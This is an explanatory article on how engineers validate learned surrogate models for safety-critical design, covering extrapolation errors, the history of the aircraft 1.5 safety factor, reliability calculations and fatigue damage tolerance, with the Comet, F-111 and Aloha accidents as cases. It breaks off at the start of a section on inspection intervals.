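# Validating learned surrogate models for safety-critical engineering beyond their training range

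## Learned surrogate models and what a held-out test shows

A learned surrogate model is a function that engineers fit to the results of simulations or physical tests and then use in place of those simulations or tests. In *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, Giacomini and Díez (2026) write the approximation as x(μ) ≈ S(μ), where μ is a list of inputs, such as panel thickness and impact speed, x is the output, such as stress or temperature, and S is the surrogate. S may be a polynomial, a neural network or some other flexible function, and it need not contain any physics.

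Engineers keep a safety margin between the condition they predict and the condition at which they expect failure, partly to absorb errors in the prediction. A surrogate that predicts well may justify a smaller margin, which would allow a lighter wing or a reactor that runs at higher power. Whether the smaller margin is justified depends on what the engineers have checked, and for which inputs.

### Why engineers build surrogates, and how

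The main attraction is speed. Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention*, built surrogates for a car from the manufacturer SEAT striking a pole side-on at 33 km/h. A simulation of such a crash takes 10 to 15 hours on a computing cluster for a full industrial vehicle model, and about 15 minutes for the reduced model in their study. The surrogate takes 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor. (The fair ratio is the one against 15 minutes, roughly 350, since the reduced model is the one the surrogate imitates.)

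This speed matters when the same calculation has to run many times, as in optimisation, control, or working out how uncertain inputs affect an output. In *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates*, Shukla, Redding and colleagues (2026) fitted a surrogate to flow simulations of 37 nose shapes for a hypersonic vehicle, then used it to evaluate 1,001 candidate shapes in about three minutes on a single processor.

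However, a surrogate saves computation only after it has made enough predictions to offset the work of building it, including generating the training data. In *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, Roohi (2026) asks authors to report this number of predictions as a break-even count. Curtosi and colleagues ran 200 simulations to generate their training data, so their surrogate cannot save computation overall before about the 200th design.

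Their procedure is fairly typical. They varied eight inputs, each within a set range: the place where the pole hits, two sheet thicknesses and five dimensions of the side structure. The outer sill, for instance, went from 1.2 to 1.8 mm thick. They simulated 200 combinations, chosen with a sampling scheme that spreads the runs over the range of every input. Each simulation gave the positions of about 280,000 points on the structure at intervals of 5 milliseconds. They used 150 of the simulations to adjust the surrogate's internal numbers, reducing the mean squared distance between predicted and simulated positions. They used another 25 to decide when to stop adjusting, and the last 25 to score the result. The best of eight network designs had a root-mean-square error of 3.20 mm, averaged over the course of the crash.

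A held-out test scores a model on data that was not used to fit it. Engineers need this test because a flexible function can pass through every training point and still swing wildly between them, which the test is good at catching. But the 25 scoring cases came from the same 200 as the rest, and Curtosi and colleagues checked that all three groups covered the inputs similarly. The score is also only an estimate from a sample, and *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) points out that its accuracy depends on the number and choice of test points.

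### One prediction, from the car to the surrogate

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much room the crash leaves for the occupant. Curtosi and colleagues measure this as the distance between the pillar behind the front door and the tunnel along the middle of the floor. A real crash produces one value of that distance. The simulation replaces the real car with equations for its materials, solved on a mesh of finite size, and this particular simulation leaves out tearing. The surrogate then replaces the simulation with a fitted function of the inputs. Write y for the real distance, M for the simulated one and S for the surrogate's prediction:

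S − y = (S − M) + (M − y)

The held-out test measured only S − M, which averaged −4.2 mm for the most accurate network, with a standard deviation of 10.1 mm over the 25 test cases. Measuring M − y, the gap between simulation and car, requires crashing a car, and running more simulations would not change that gap. As Roohi puts it, a surrogate "cannot be more right than its teacher", although two errors of opposite sign can cancel at some input, which engineers cannot rely on. The same limit applies to fluid flow, where most data sets fix the turbulence model, the meshing procedure and the discretisation, according to *Fluid Intelligence* (2025). A surrogate fitted to such data reproduces the output of one set of choices. Fitting to physical tests instead removes the dependence on M but introduces the errors of the instruments and the test rig.

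The sign of the error matters as much as its size. A positive S − M here is dangerous because it means that the surrogate overstates the room left for the occupant. One of the networks, which had no explicit treatment of contact between parts, overstated this room by 46.0 mm on average, although its error averaged over the whole structure was only 13.6 mm. Shukla and colleagues give a starker example of how a low average error can hide large errors where they matter. Drag and heating depend on the air flow at the vehicle's wall, but in one of their meshes only about one point in 190 lies on the wall, so the average error over the flow field can be very small even when every number a designer uses has a large error.

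So far y has stood for a single value, but nominally identical cars differ slightly in their steel and welds, and no two impacts are exactly the same. Scatter is this real variation in loads, materials or manufacture. Model error is the difference between a prediction and the true value that comes from an imperfect or poorly informed model. More knowledge can reduce model error, but it does not remove scatter.

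*FLOATBench* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) simulated fatigue damage in the towers of floating wind turbines, running each combination of wind and waves six times with different random patterns of gusts. The spread among the six results is scatter, which a better estimate of the average wind speed would not reduce. If a surrogate misses the average of the results, that is model error. Some simulation methods also use random numbers internally, which adds sampling noise to the training data. More computing reduces this noise, and Roohi recommends comparing the surrogate's error with the difference between two runs of the simulator on the same case. Margins would still have to cover the scatter even if the surrogate were perfect, so better prediction can justify cutting only the part of a margin that exists because of model error.

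### Four checks that answer different questions

A surrogate's reported accuracy depends on what it is compared with and where the test inputs come from, two choices that readers easily confuse. Comparing the surrogate with a simulator measures S − M, while comparing it with experiment measures S − y, to within the measurement uncertainty. In a random held-out test, engineers draw the inputs at random from the same collection as the training data. In a withheld-regime test, they deliberately leave a whole region of conditions out of the fit and test there. Roohi finds that most studies in his field, the flow of very thin gases, use only random held-out tests against a simulator.

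Ribeiro and colleagues tested both kinds of split on the same simulator, with the same amount of training data. Under the random split, the ten best surrogates for each tower had errors of roughly 2–4%, and none of the 142,200 test rows per tower lay outside the region covered by the training data. For the other split, they removed the lowest and highest winds and waves from the training data, along with a few levels in between, and tested on what they had removed. The best surrogate's error rose to 6–7%, an average that includes many points that were easy to predict. Errors were 6 to 20 times as high where the wind lay outside the training range as they were close to the training data, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as high where the waves did.

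They also withheld an entire tower from training. For the most unusual of the three towers, the best surrogate's predictions were too low, with an error of 42%. The percentages are errors in a load-like quantity whose cube is proportional to fatigue damage, so if every prediction were 42% too low, the estimated damage would be about a fifth of the actual damage.

The ranking of the surrogates also changed. The best overall performers on the three towers ranked 23rd, 11th and 11th when both wind and waves were outside the training range. The best performer under those conditions kept its error to 5–8%, so extrapolation does not have to fail. But it ranked only 79th, 73rd and 69th overall, so selecting a surrogate by average score would have missed it.

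A comparison with measurements shows a similar gap. The surrogate in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) predicts the size of droplets that a microfluidic device produces. It errs by about 5% on random splits of an 868-row table and by about 11% on 64 results from four other sources. Its 90% prediction intervals contained only 55% of the outside values.

### Why a low error inside the range says little about the outside

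A small calculation shows how this can happen without any mistake in the fitting. A slender column with a slight bow bends further when a load compresses it. In the textbook theory the load multiplies the bow by 1/(1 − r), where r is the load divided by the load at which the column buckles. Suppose an engineer does not know this formula and has three exact results, at r = 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The parabola through them is

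S(r) = 1 + (2/3)r + (8/3)r²

and it will serve as the surrogate.

| Load ratio r | True multiplier | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.111 | 1.093 | −1.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.250 | 1.240 | −0.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.429 | 1.440 | +0.8% |
| 0.4 | 1.667 | 1.693 | +1.6% |
| 0.6 | 2.500 | 2.360 | −5.6% |
| 0.8 | 5.000 | 3.240 | −35.2% |
| 0.9 | 10.000 | 3.760 | −62.4% |

The first four rows are a held-out test, and the surrogate passes it. A thousand more test points between 0 and 0.5 would only confirm the result, because the error in that interval never exceeds 1.61%. Above 0.5, the surrogate almost entirely fails to predict the approach of buckling, and its error is on the unsafe side.

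Collecting more training data from the same interval would not help much either. Up to r = 0.5, the parabola and the true formula differ so little that a few per cent of scatter in the data would hide the difference. An engineer who knew the theory of buckling would choose the formula and extrapolate without error, but on the basis of the theory, not the data. Roohi says much the same of neural networks, whose curves continue smoothly beyond the training conditions because of the mathematical functions inside the network, not because of how gases behave. When his own group withheld the extreme values of each input, the error was routinely several times the error in the interior. He adds that random splits are especially uninformative when the training cases lie close together, since each test case then has a near-duplicate in the training set.

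### Inside every range and still far from the data

The end of the training range is easy to see with one input but harder to see with two. Strong winds and high waves tend to occur together, so Ribeiro and colleagues chose the wave heights separately for each wind speed. Suppose a set of records runs from 1 m waves at a wind speed of 5 m/s up to 8 m waves at 25 m/s. A 25 m/s wind over 1 m waves, as when a storm has only just arrived, is within the recorded range of each input, but no record is close to that combination.

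More inputs make the problem worse. The crash surrogate has eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to set every input to either its lowest or its highest value. Curtosi and colleagues trained on 150 simulations, so at least 106 of those combinations have no training case of their own, however evenly the sampling covers each input separately. The training range therefore has to mean the region of joint conditions that the data cover adequately, and engineers need some measure of distance from the data to find its edge. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that closeness to the training points was a better guide to accuracy than whether a new point fell inside their outer boundary.

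### Three uses of a surrogate

Let L be the level at which engineers expect failure, S the surrogate's prediction, y the true value and m the margin. If engineers accept a design when S + m ≤ L, the true value does not exceed L as long as y − S ≤ m. The margin therefore has to be at least as large as the amount by which the surrogate under-predicts, at every input where someone relies on it. How much evidence is needed to show this depends on whether the surrogate is used to replace a calculation while the margin stays the same, to support a smaller margin inside the training range, or to support a smaller margin outside it.

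Replacing a calculation is the least demanding use of a surrogate. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) recommends using a surrogate to rank large batches of car shapes, while full flow simulation remains the "judge of record" for the few that matter. A bad prediction then wastes time or leaves a good design unexplored. Ribeiro and colleagues take the same position on turbine towers, where final verification still requires a certification-grade analysis. If engineers drop the final simulation, however, the surrogate's error starts to use up a safety margin set for other reasons, such as the factor of 1.5 on aircraft loads, even though the margin on paper has not changed.

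Held-out tests are relevant evidence for a smaller margin inside the training range, but average error is the wrong statistic. The engineers need a limit on large under-predictions of the quantity that governs failure. They also need experiments to address M − y, which a test against the simulator does not measure.

A smaller margin is hardest to justify outside the training range, because a random held-out test contains no cases from there. A withheld-regime test does contain some and is much better evidence, but its result applies only to the regime that the engineers withheld. If they fitted the column surrogate up to r = 0.5 and then tested it at 0.6, they would find an error of 5.6%, but could not tell from this that the error at 0.9 is 62%.

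## The 1.5 safety factor on aircraft structures

The main margin against structural failure in a large aeroplane is a legally required safety factor of 1.5. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* section requires engineers to multiply the limit load, the highest load they expect in service, by this factor to get the ultimate load. If the limit load on a wing is 1,000 kN, the wing has to withstand 1,500 kN. The US rule dates in its present form from 1970, and European rules use the same factor, according to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*.

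The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008) provisions for small aeroplanes require the structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may deform permanently but must hold for at least three seconds. A part's reserve factor is the load it can carry divided by the load it must carry, so a wing that could carry 1,575 kN in the example above would have a reserve factor of 1.05.

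The factor applies to the load, and deflections and stresses need not rise in proportion. The bow in the slightly bowed column, for example, grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). If limit load is half the column's buckling load, the bow is 2 times its original size at limit load and 4 times at ultimate load, where r is 0.75. The parabola that closely matched the data up to r = 0.5 predicts 3 times at ultimate load. A surrogate fitted only to results up to limit load therefore has to extrapolate to ultimate load, which determines whether the part passes.

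The margin the factor provides also depends on the accuracy of the limit load it multiplies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires engineers to validate their load calculation methods with in-flight measurements unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

### Where the number came from

Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, trace the 1.5 factor to American military flying in the 1920s and 1930s; nobody derived it from a probability of failure. Designers then gave each type of aeroplane a design load, expressed as a multiple of its weight (in g), and generally assumed that this was about twice any load it would meet in the air. Flight tests recorded loads much closer to the design values. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a PW-1 fighter designed for 8.5 g, and a later fighter, the PW-9, reached 9 g against a design load of 12 g, a ratio of 1.33. Pilots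 were reaching two-thirds of the design load or more and returning with undamaged aeroplanes. Limiting flight loads to two-thirds of the design load gives a factor of 1.5. The Army Air Corps adopted this factor for tail loads in 1930 and for the whole structure in March 1934.

The evidence was thin even then. Muller and Schmid describe two reports that used the same measurements of the PW-9's tail loads, which were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low, while the other assumed 1.5 and took the data as support. Mr Epstein, the Air Corps engineer who wrote its structural specification, later described the number as an opinion about what was representative of service flying.

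A different account still circulates. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) attributes the 1.5 factor to the aluminium alloy 17ST, which it says broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it started to deform permanently. However, *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, cites a 1940 handbook that put that ratio at 1.72 for plain 17ST sheet. The Air Corps began using the alloy that did have a ratio near 1.5 only after the rule for tail loads was introduced.

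### What the factor is meant to cover

The 1.5 factor came from flying experience, so nobody ever divided it into shares for different kinds of error. Engineers still disagree about what it covers. Zipay and colleagues, who worked on structures at NASA, say it covers accidental loads above limit load, the extra deflection those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed.

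Loads occasionally exceed the limit. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence well beyond its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP survived a dive in which the people on board felt up to 5 g. The allowance for thin parts is easier to quantify. For Space Shuttle parts sized by strength, analysts could assume the average thickness on the drawing or 1.10 times the minimum, whichever was less. A part could therefore be up to 9% thinner than the analysis assumed and still pass inspection.

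Zipay and colleagues are equally firm about what the factor does not cover, with errors in structural analysis at the top of the list. They argue that 1.5 predates digital computers, so no part of it can be meant to compensate for the idealisations in a computer model. They also exclude scatter in material strength and mistakes in manufacture, and regard it as luck if the factor saves a part with misdrilled holes.

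Raju and colleagues, also at NASA, say nearly the opposite. They list the accuracy of the analysis and the limits of modelling methods among the things that determine the factor, and exclude uncertainty in external loads. Engineers have sometimes followed this reading. In one Shuttle waiver they reproduce, NASA accepted a larger safety factor for adhesive joints in the rocket nozzle to compensate for an analysis that left out stresses remaining from manufacture.

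This disagreement affects whether a surrogate can justify a smaller margin. If Zipay and colleagues are right, a more accurate model gives no reason to reduce the 1.5 factor, because none of it was there to cover model error. Raju and colleagues' account might allow some reduction, but they do not say how much. The current US rules for small aeroplanes, in the eCFR, require extra margin without settling the question. Engineers must determine a special factor for any part with an uncertain critical design value and apply it on top of the ordinary loads.

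### Material strengths and the full-scale test

Engineers account for scatter in material strength before they apply the factor, by using a deliberately low strength calculated from test samples. At least 99% of the material should exceed the A-basis value, and at least 90% should exceed the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. The 95/95 limit for reactor fuel is the same kind of limit. According to Larsen and Raju in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, engineers usually use the A-basis value where a single member carries the load, and the B-basis value where other members could take over if one failed.

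Suppose that 30 samples of an alloy have an average strength of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the B-basis value is about 464 MPa and the A-basis value about 439 MPa. With the same average and standard deviation from only 10 samples, the values would fall to about 453 and 420 MPa, so engineers with less data have to assume a weaker material. A surrogate's prediction without an uncertainty estimate includes no such reduction, and it doesn't show whether there were many training cases nearby or none.

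Engineers check the whole chain of loads, materials and analysis by loading a complete airframe in a rig. US rules for large aeroplanes accept analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. The test can reveal errors that a good analysis missed. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke at about 1.45 times limit load, about 3% below the required 1.5, and Airbus had to reinforce it.

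The test therefore measures M − y, the gap between model and reality, but only for one airframe and a few load cases. If the average strength of an aircraft type equaled the ultimate load, a single airframe would have roughly an even chance of passing, and engineers could infer little from the result about the weakest aircraft in the fleet.

Some spacecraft engineers have tried to avoid testing by using a higher safety factor. Zipay and colleagues found that 2.0 had become an unofficial rule for untested parts after projects such as the Long Duration Exposure Facility used it for particular items. Skylab used 3.0 for its untested launch shroud, and NASA's Goddard centre recommends 2.6. Zipay and colleagues reject the practice because an engineer who has misunderstood how the load travels through a structure may be wrong by a larger factor than any of these. Raju and colleagues were more open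 to it and recommended studying what the factor for untested hardware should be.

### Lower factors in spaceflight

NASA's standard factor for metal spacecraft structures is 1.4. Zipay and colleagues trace it to a booster for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane, for which the Air Force combined a factor of 1.4 on breaking strength with 1.1 on the stress at which permanent deformation begins. NASA programmes later kept the 1.4 and generally reduced the 1.1 to 1.0. To compensate for the lower factor, engineers reduced the chance that a vehicle would exceed limit load. They updated the ascent software on the day of launch, restricted flight during re-entry, and compared their structural models with measurements taken in flight.

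The lower factor was chosen to save weight, though the saving is modest. Zipay and colleagues estimate from a study of aluminium aeroplanes built between 1930 and 1950 that reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4% of structural weight, and reducing it to 1.25 saves about 10%. The risk changes much faster. They illustrate this with a simple model in which loads follow a normal distribution and every structure fails exactly at ultimate load. If limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, the chance that a load exceeds ultimate load is about 3 in a million for a factor of 1.5, 13 in a million for 1.4 and 88 in a million for 1.25.

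The Shuttle's external tank is a rare case in which engineers reduced a factor because they knew some loads better than others. Larsen and Raju describe how its designers separated "highly predictable" loads, such as steady thrust and weight, from the rest. They used 1.25 for the predictable share and 1.4 for the remainder:

combined factor = (predictable share × 1.25) + (remaining share × 1.4)

They allowed this only where predictable loads made up at least 75% of the total, so the combined factor ranged from 1.25 to 1.29. The change contributed to a redesign that took 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg) off the tank.

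### Calculating reliability instead

The alternative to a fixed factor is to calculate the probability of failure and design to an acceptable value. Let R be the strength of a part and L the load on it, both uncertain, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed. The part fails when R − L is negative. The average gap is the difference between the two means, and the variances add, so the reliability index is

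β = (mean of R − mean of L) / √(σ_R² + σ_L²)

where σ_R and σ_L are the standard deviations. The index counts how many standard deviations separate the average case from failure. The failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an index of 2 corresponds to about 0.023 and an index of 3 to about 0.0013.

Parts with the same ratio of mean strength to mean load can differ greatly in this probability. Suppose the mean load is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and two parts each have a mean strength of 1.5. If the first part's strength has a standard deviation of 0.05, its index is 4.47 and it fails about 4 times in a million. If the second part's strength has a standard deviation of 0.15, its index is 2.77 and it fails about 2,800 times in a million, roughly 700 times as often.

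Civil engineers already design to target reliabilities. They use a version of the index for quantities that cannot be negative, which replaces the difference between the means with the logarithm of their ratio. Larsen and Raju report that the committees behind the US steel code chose an index of 3.0 for beams and columns and 4.5 for the connections between them. For buildings in general, the acceptable annual probability of failure ranges from 1.25 in 10,000, where the risk to life is low, to 1 in 10 million for essential facilities.

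### What a smaller model error is worth

Model error enters the calculation as a third variance under the square root. In the following example, all quantities are in units of the mean load. The mean strength is 1.50, and the standard deviations are 0.09 for strength, 0.10 for load and 0.10 for model error. The index is then

β = (1.50 − 1.00) / √(0.09² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 2.98

and the failure probability is about 0.0014. (The 1.50 here is a multiple of the mean load, whereas the legal factor multiplies limit load. If limit load were three standard deviations above the mean, the law would require a strength of 1.95, so a real wing should be far safer than this.)

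Now suppose engineers replace the model with a surrogate fitted to good experimental data, and the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of only 0.03. They can keep the same index with a mean strength of about 1.41, so they build the part to that strength. Later they use the surrogate outside its training range, where its error has a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Situation | Mean strength | Model error | Index | Failure probability |
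|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.50 | 0.10 | 2.98 | 0.0014 |
| Surrogate inside its range | 1.41 | 0.03 | 2.98 | 0.0014 |
| Surrogate outside its range | 1.41 | 0.15 | 2.04 | 0.021 |
| Same error, original strength | 1.50 | 0.15 | 2.48 | 0.0065 |

The failure probability rises about 14 times, from 0.0014 to 0.021. If the engineers had kept the original strength, the same error would have raised it less than five times. The possible gain is also limited. Even a perfect surrogate would lower the required strength only to 1.40, because strength and load would still vary. By the relation Zipay and colleagues use for old aluminium aeroplanes, a 6% reduction in strength would save less than 4% of structural weight. Even that saving may be lost, because Muller and Schmid note that requirements for fatigue life and crack growth also add weight.

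These numbers are less reliable than they look because they assume that model error is normally distributed with an average of zero. A surrogate may instead be wrong in the same direction throughout a region. If the surrogate with an error of 0.03 also overstated strength by 0.10 everywhere, the failure probability at a strength of 1.41 would be about 0.012. A normal distribution also makes very large errors almost impossible, although a surrogate's errors often have heavier tails.

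The formula also adds model error to scatter as if both varied from one aircraft to the next, but every aircraft of a type shares the same model error. If the original model overstated strength by 0.20, or two of its standard deviations, every aircraft built to that design would have a failure probability of about 0.013, rather than 0.0014, which is an average over the errors the model might have had.

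### When the surrogate estimates its own error

A single figure for model error is a simplification. Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, let the error vary with the inputs. They use a Gaussian process, a type of surrogate that gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each input x. The standard deviation is small near the training points and grows away from them. If Y is the remaining distance to failure, so that the part fails when Y is below zero, they write

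Y = μ(X) + Uσ(X)

where X stands for the scattered inputs, such as loads and dimensions, and U is a standard normal variable that represents the surrogate's error.

Once U has a fixed value, Y is an ordinary function of X. Tootchi and Du can then estimate the probability of failure due to scatter alone, w(U), with a standard approximation called the first-order reliability method. It finds the most probable combination of inputs that leads to failure and treats the boundary of the failure region as straight at that point. They repeat this for a handful of values of U, typically 5 to 20, and add up the results with suitable weights:

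p = c₁w(u₁) + c₂w(u₂) + … + cₘw(uₘ)

The values and weights come from Gauss-Hermite quadrature, a rule for averaging over a normal distribution with few calculations. The spread among the w values shows how much the answer depends on the surrogate's error, and Tootchi and Du suggest wider margins where that spread is large.

In their first example, the true failure probability is known to be 0.0040. The distance to failure is Y = 0.5√(X + 4) − 0.58, where X is a standard normal variable. They fitted the surrogate to three points, all far from the failure boundary. Their method gave a failure probability of 0.00084, within about 1% of the result from random sampling of the same surrogate. The averaging was therefore accurate, but the answer was just over a fifth of the true value, even though it included the surrogate's own estimate of its uncertainty.

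The standard deviation of w was as large as its mean, which was a warning. But the true probability was nearly four standard deviations above the mean, so an engineer who added two for safety would still have underestimated it. When Tootchi and Du added training points, including one near the failure boundary, the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability was 0.0051, about 28% too high.

Their second example is a shaft under a random force and torque. With 200 training points, random sampling of the surrogate gave a failure probability of 0.0012, against 0.0010 for the original formula. For the third, a loaded bracket, they fitted the surrogate to only ten simulations. The method gave 0.0016, with a standard deviation almost four times as large. They compared this only with other calculations on the same surrogate, because running the simulation often enough would have taken too much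 computing time. The comparison therefore can't show whether 0.0016 is close to the simulation's failure probability, let alone a real bracket's.

Tootchi and Du's first example is evidence against their conclusion that the method gives robust estimates even when data are scarce. The method accurately carries a surrogate's estimated uncertainty through to the failure probability, but it cannot correct an uncertainty estimate that is too small.

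### Fixed factors and errors nobody has listed

The case for calculating reliability is strong. Raju and colleagues object that a fixed factor doesn't tell engineers how reliable a part is, so they cannot compare design options by reliability, and that it makes some parts heavier than they need to be without making the vehicle safer. Calculating reliability also shows where better knowledge would help most, which a fixed factor cannot do.

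Larsen and Raju favour a compromise that civil engineers have used for decades, which keeps simple factors but sets a separate one for each kind of load and each way of failing. One rule for buildings multiplies permanent weight by 1.2 and the load from people and furniture by 1.6, because that load is harder to predict. For a steel member in tension, designers may count on 90% of its strength against stretching but only 75% of its strength against rupture. Committees calibrate the factors so that structures reach a target reliability. The calibration for steel buildings took seven years of research. For aerospace, NASA or the Federal Aviation Administration would first have to choose a target.

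A calculation includes only the errors that someone thought to put in. Muller and Schmid mention poor maintenance, wrong assembly, parts with the wrong heat treatment, and aircraft lost to interactions between airflow and structure that designers had not anticipated. The standard deviations in the worked example cover none of these. A fixed factor gives some protection against them, although nobody can say how much, and Zipay and colleagues would add that engineers should never count on it.

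Muller and Schmid also draw on a civil engineering study of whether structures would still be safe under the same design rules once computers had made rigorous analysis routine. Designers of some structures had long used simplified calculations, which called for up to 70% more steel than a rigorous analysis and so gave the structures a large reserve that no rule required. Muller and Schmid thought that the study's question applied equally to the 1.5 factor. An accurate surrogate could likewise let designers remove material that cautious approximations had left in place, even if the legal factor stayed at 1.5.

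This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to reduce the factor, although it does not show that 1.5 is the right number, and a reserve that exists by accident may be in the wrong place. The designers of the Shuttle tank met that burden in a limited way, by using a lower factor only for loads they could predict well and keeping 1.4 for everything else. A surrogate could support a similar reduction under conditions where experiments have measured its error. Outside those conditions, engineers would have to guess the model error in the reliability index, and in the worked example a guess of 0.03 instead of 0.15 made failure 14 times as likely.

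## How damage tolerance sets inspection intervals

The 1.5 factor protects a structure against a single load that is too high. Metal can also crack under much smaller loads that recur thousands of times, a process called fatigue. The skin of a pressurised cabin stretches slightly on every flight, and a small crack at a rivet hole can lengthen each time until the skin tears under a normal load.

Damage tolerance is the practice of assuming that cracks exist and inspecting often enough to find them before they become dangerous. Engineers decide how often to inspect by calculating how fast the cracks grow. A surrogate that predicted growth more accurately could justify longer intervals, which would save airlines time and money. But if the surrogate underestimated growth, a crack could become dangerous between inspections.

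### The Comet and the limits of a strength test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952. De Havilland tested sections of its cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and the British Air Registration Board believed that a cabin strong enough to survive this would not fail from fatigue. On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. G-ALYY crashed near Naples on 8 April after 900 flights.

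The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that fatigue had burst the aircraft's cabin. Investigators had too little wreckage from a second Comet, G-ALYY, to be certain, but the same explanation fitted. Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put another Comet in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly. Its cabin, which De Havilland had expected to last about 10,000 flights, split at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,060, including those it had made before the test.

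De Havilland had run its own fatigue test in 1953 on a cabin section that lasted 18,000 cycles. Engineers had already loaded that section to twice the working pressure, and Sir Arnold Hall, the Establishment's director, suggested that this had prolonged its life. A high load permanently stretches the metal where the stress is greatest. When the load comes off, the surrounding metal squeezes that spot, which slows later cracking. The section also ended in a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stresses around them. The test therefore measured the life of a cabin in a condition that no Comet in service shared. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, a 1956 revision of the British rules asked for a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

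Another weakness was that De Havilland had calculated the average stress over two or three inches of skin near the window corners, not the stress at the very edge of the window, where the tank-tested cabin had cracked. It estimated 28,000 pounds per square inch (about 190 MPa), while the Establishment later used measurements to estimate 43,000 (about 300 MPa) at the edge. The inquiry's technical assessors warned against comparing the two figures directly. Both could be right, but the cabin's life depended on the higher stress at the edge.

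### Safe life and the loss of an F-111

On 13 March 1958, two American B-47 bombers broke up in flight from fatigue in separate accidents. The US Air Force responded by giving each type of aircraft a safe life. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) describes the method. To set the safe life, engineers put a test aircraft through simulated flights until it fails, then divide its life in the test by a scatter factor, usually four, because some aircraft will be weaker than the one they tested. With a factor of four, a fighter meant to fly 4,000 hours has to survive 16,000 in the test.

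A factor of four does not suit every material. Lincoln calculates that aluminium structures may need about 3.5, but that high-strength steel, whose fatigue life varies more, may need as much as 13.

The F-111's wing structure was made of high-strength steel. One test article survived 16,000 simulated hours, and the Air Force approved a life of 6,000 hours, more than a quarter of the test duration, because the test loads were harsher than those it expected in service. On 22 December 1969, an F-111A crashed after about 100 hours of flight when a fitting in its left wing broke. The steel had cracked during manufacture, and three inspection methods had missed the crack. In the magnetic inspection, the field was too weak at that spot. Ultrasound could not detect a flaw at that angle, and the crack was probably too tight to show on an X-ray.

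Even with a scatter factor of 13, the test would have supported a safe life of about 1,200 hours, twelve times as long as this aircraft lasted. The factor allows for variation among sound aircraft, but this one had a defect that the test article did not. The Air Force therefore adopted damage tolerance, which assumes that every aircraft may have such a defect.

### Fail-safe structures and Aloha Airlines

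After the Comet accidents, regulators of large airliners required fail-safe design, in which if one member breaks, the others carry its load. According to the consultancy Daytonaero, an early US rule required the damaged structure to carry 80% of limit load multiplied by 1.15, or 92%. But this protection lasts only until the next member breaks, so inspectors have to find the damage before then. Lincoln writes that the Air Force learned this conclusively when it lost an F-4 fighter in January 1973.

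Fail-safe design also relies on the neighbouring structure being sound. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost about 18 feet (5.5 m) of its upper fuselage in flight. A flight attendant was swept overboard, but the pilots landed safely. The aircraft had made almost 90,000 takeoffs in 19 years (Los Angeles Times, 1988). According to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, the design should have limited any damage to about 40 inches (1 m). But small cracks at many neighbouring rivet holes, which engineers call widespread fatigue damage, probably joined up.

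The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the fatigue damage and failed bonding in the joint.

### The current rule

The main US rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.571 of the federal regulations, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*. It requires manufacturers to show that an aeroplane will avoid catastrophic failure from fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects or accidental damage throughout its operational life. They must evaluate the damage tolerance of every part that could contribute to such a failure. They may use a safe life instead only where damage tolerance is impractical, and landing gear is the usual example.

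A 1998 amendment addressed the kind of cracking seen on the Aloha aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in the Federal Register (1998) that the existing rule needed criteria for when inspections should begin and some assurance that widespread cracking would not occur during the aeroplane's intended service. In 2010 the FAA also required a limit of validity, as AINonline's *FAA issues final transport category fatigue rule* (2010) reported. This limit is the number of flights or hours for which the engineering data support the maintenance programme. Manufacturers must demonstrate with full-scale fatigue tests that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before that limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Part 26* also applies the requirement to many existing types above 75,000 pounds (34 tonnes).

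Airlines may not fly an aeroplane past its limit of validity unless the FAA approves a higher one. The limit is in effect a legal ban on extrapolation, and a surrogate's predictions are not enough to raise it without new test evidence.

### From an assumed crack to an interval

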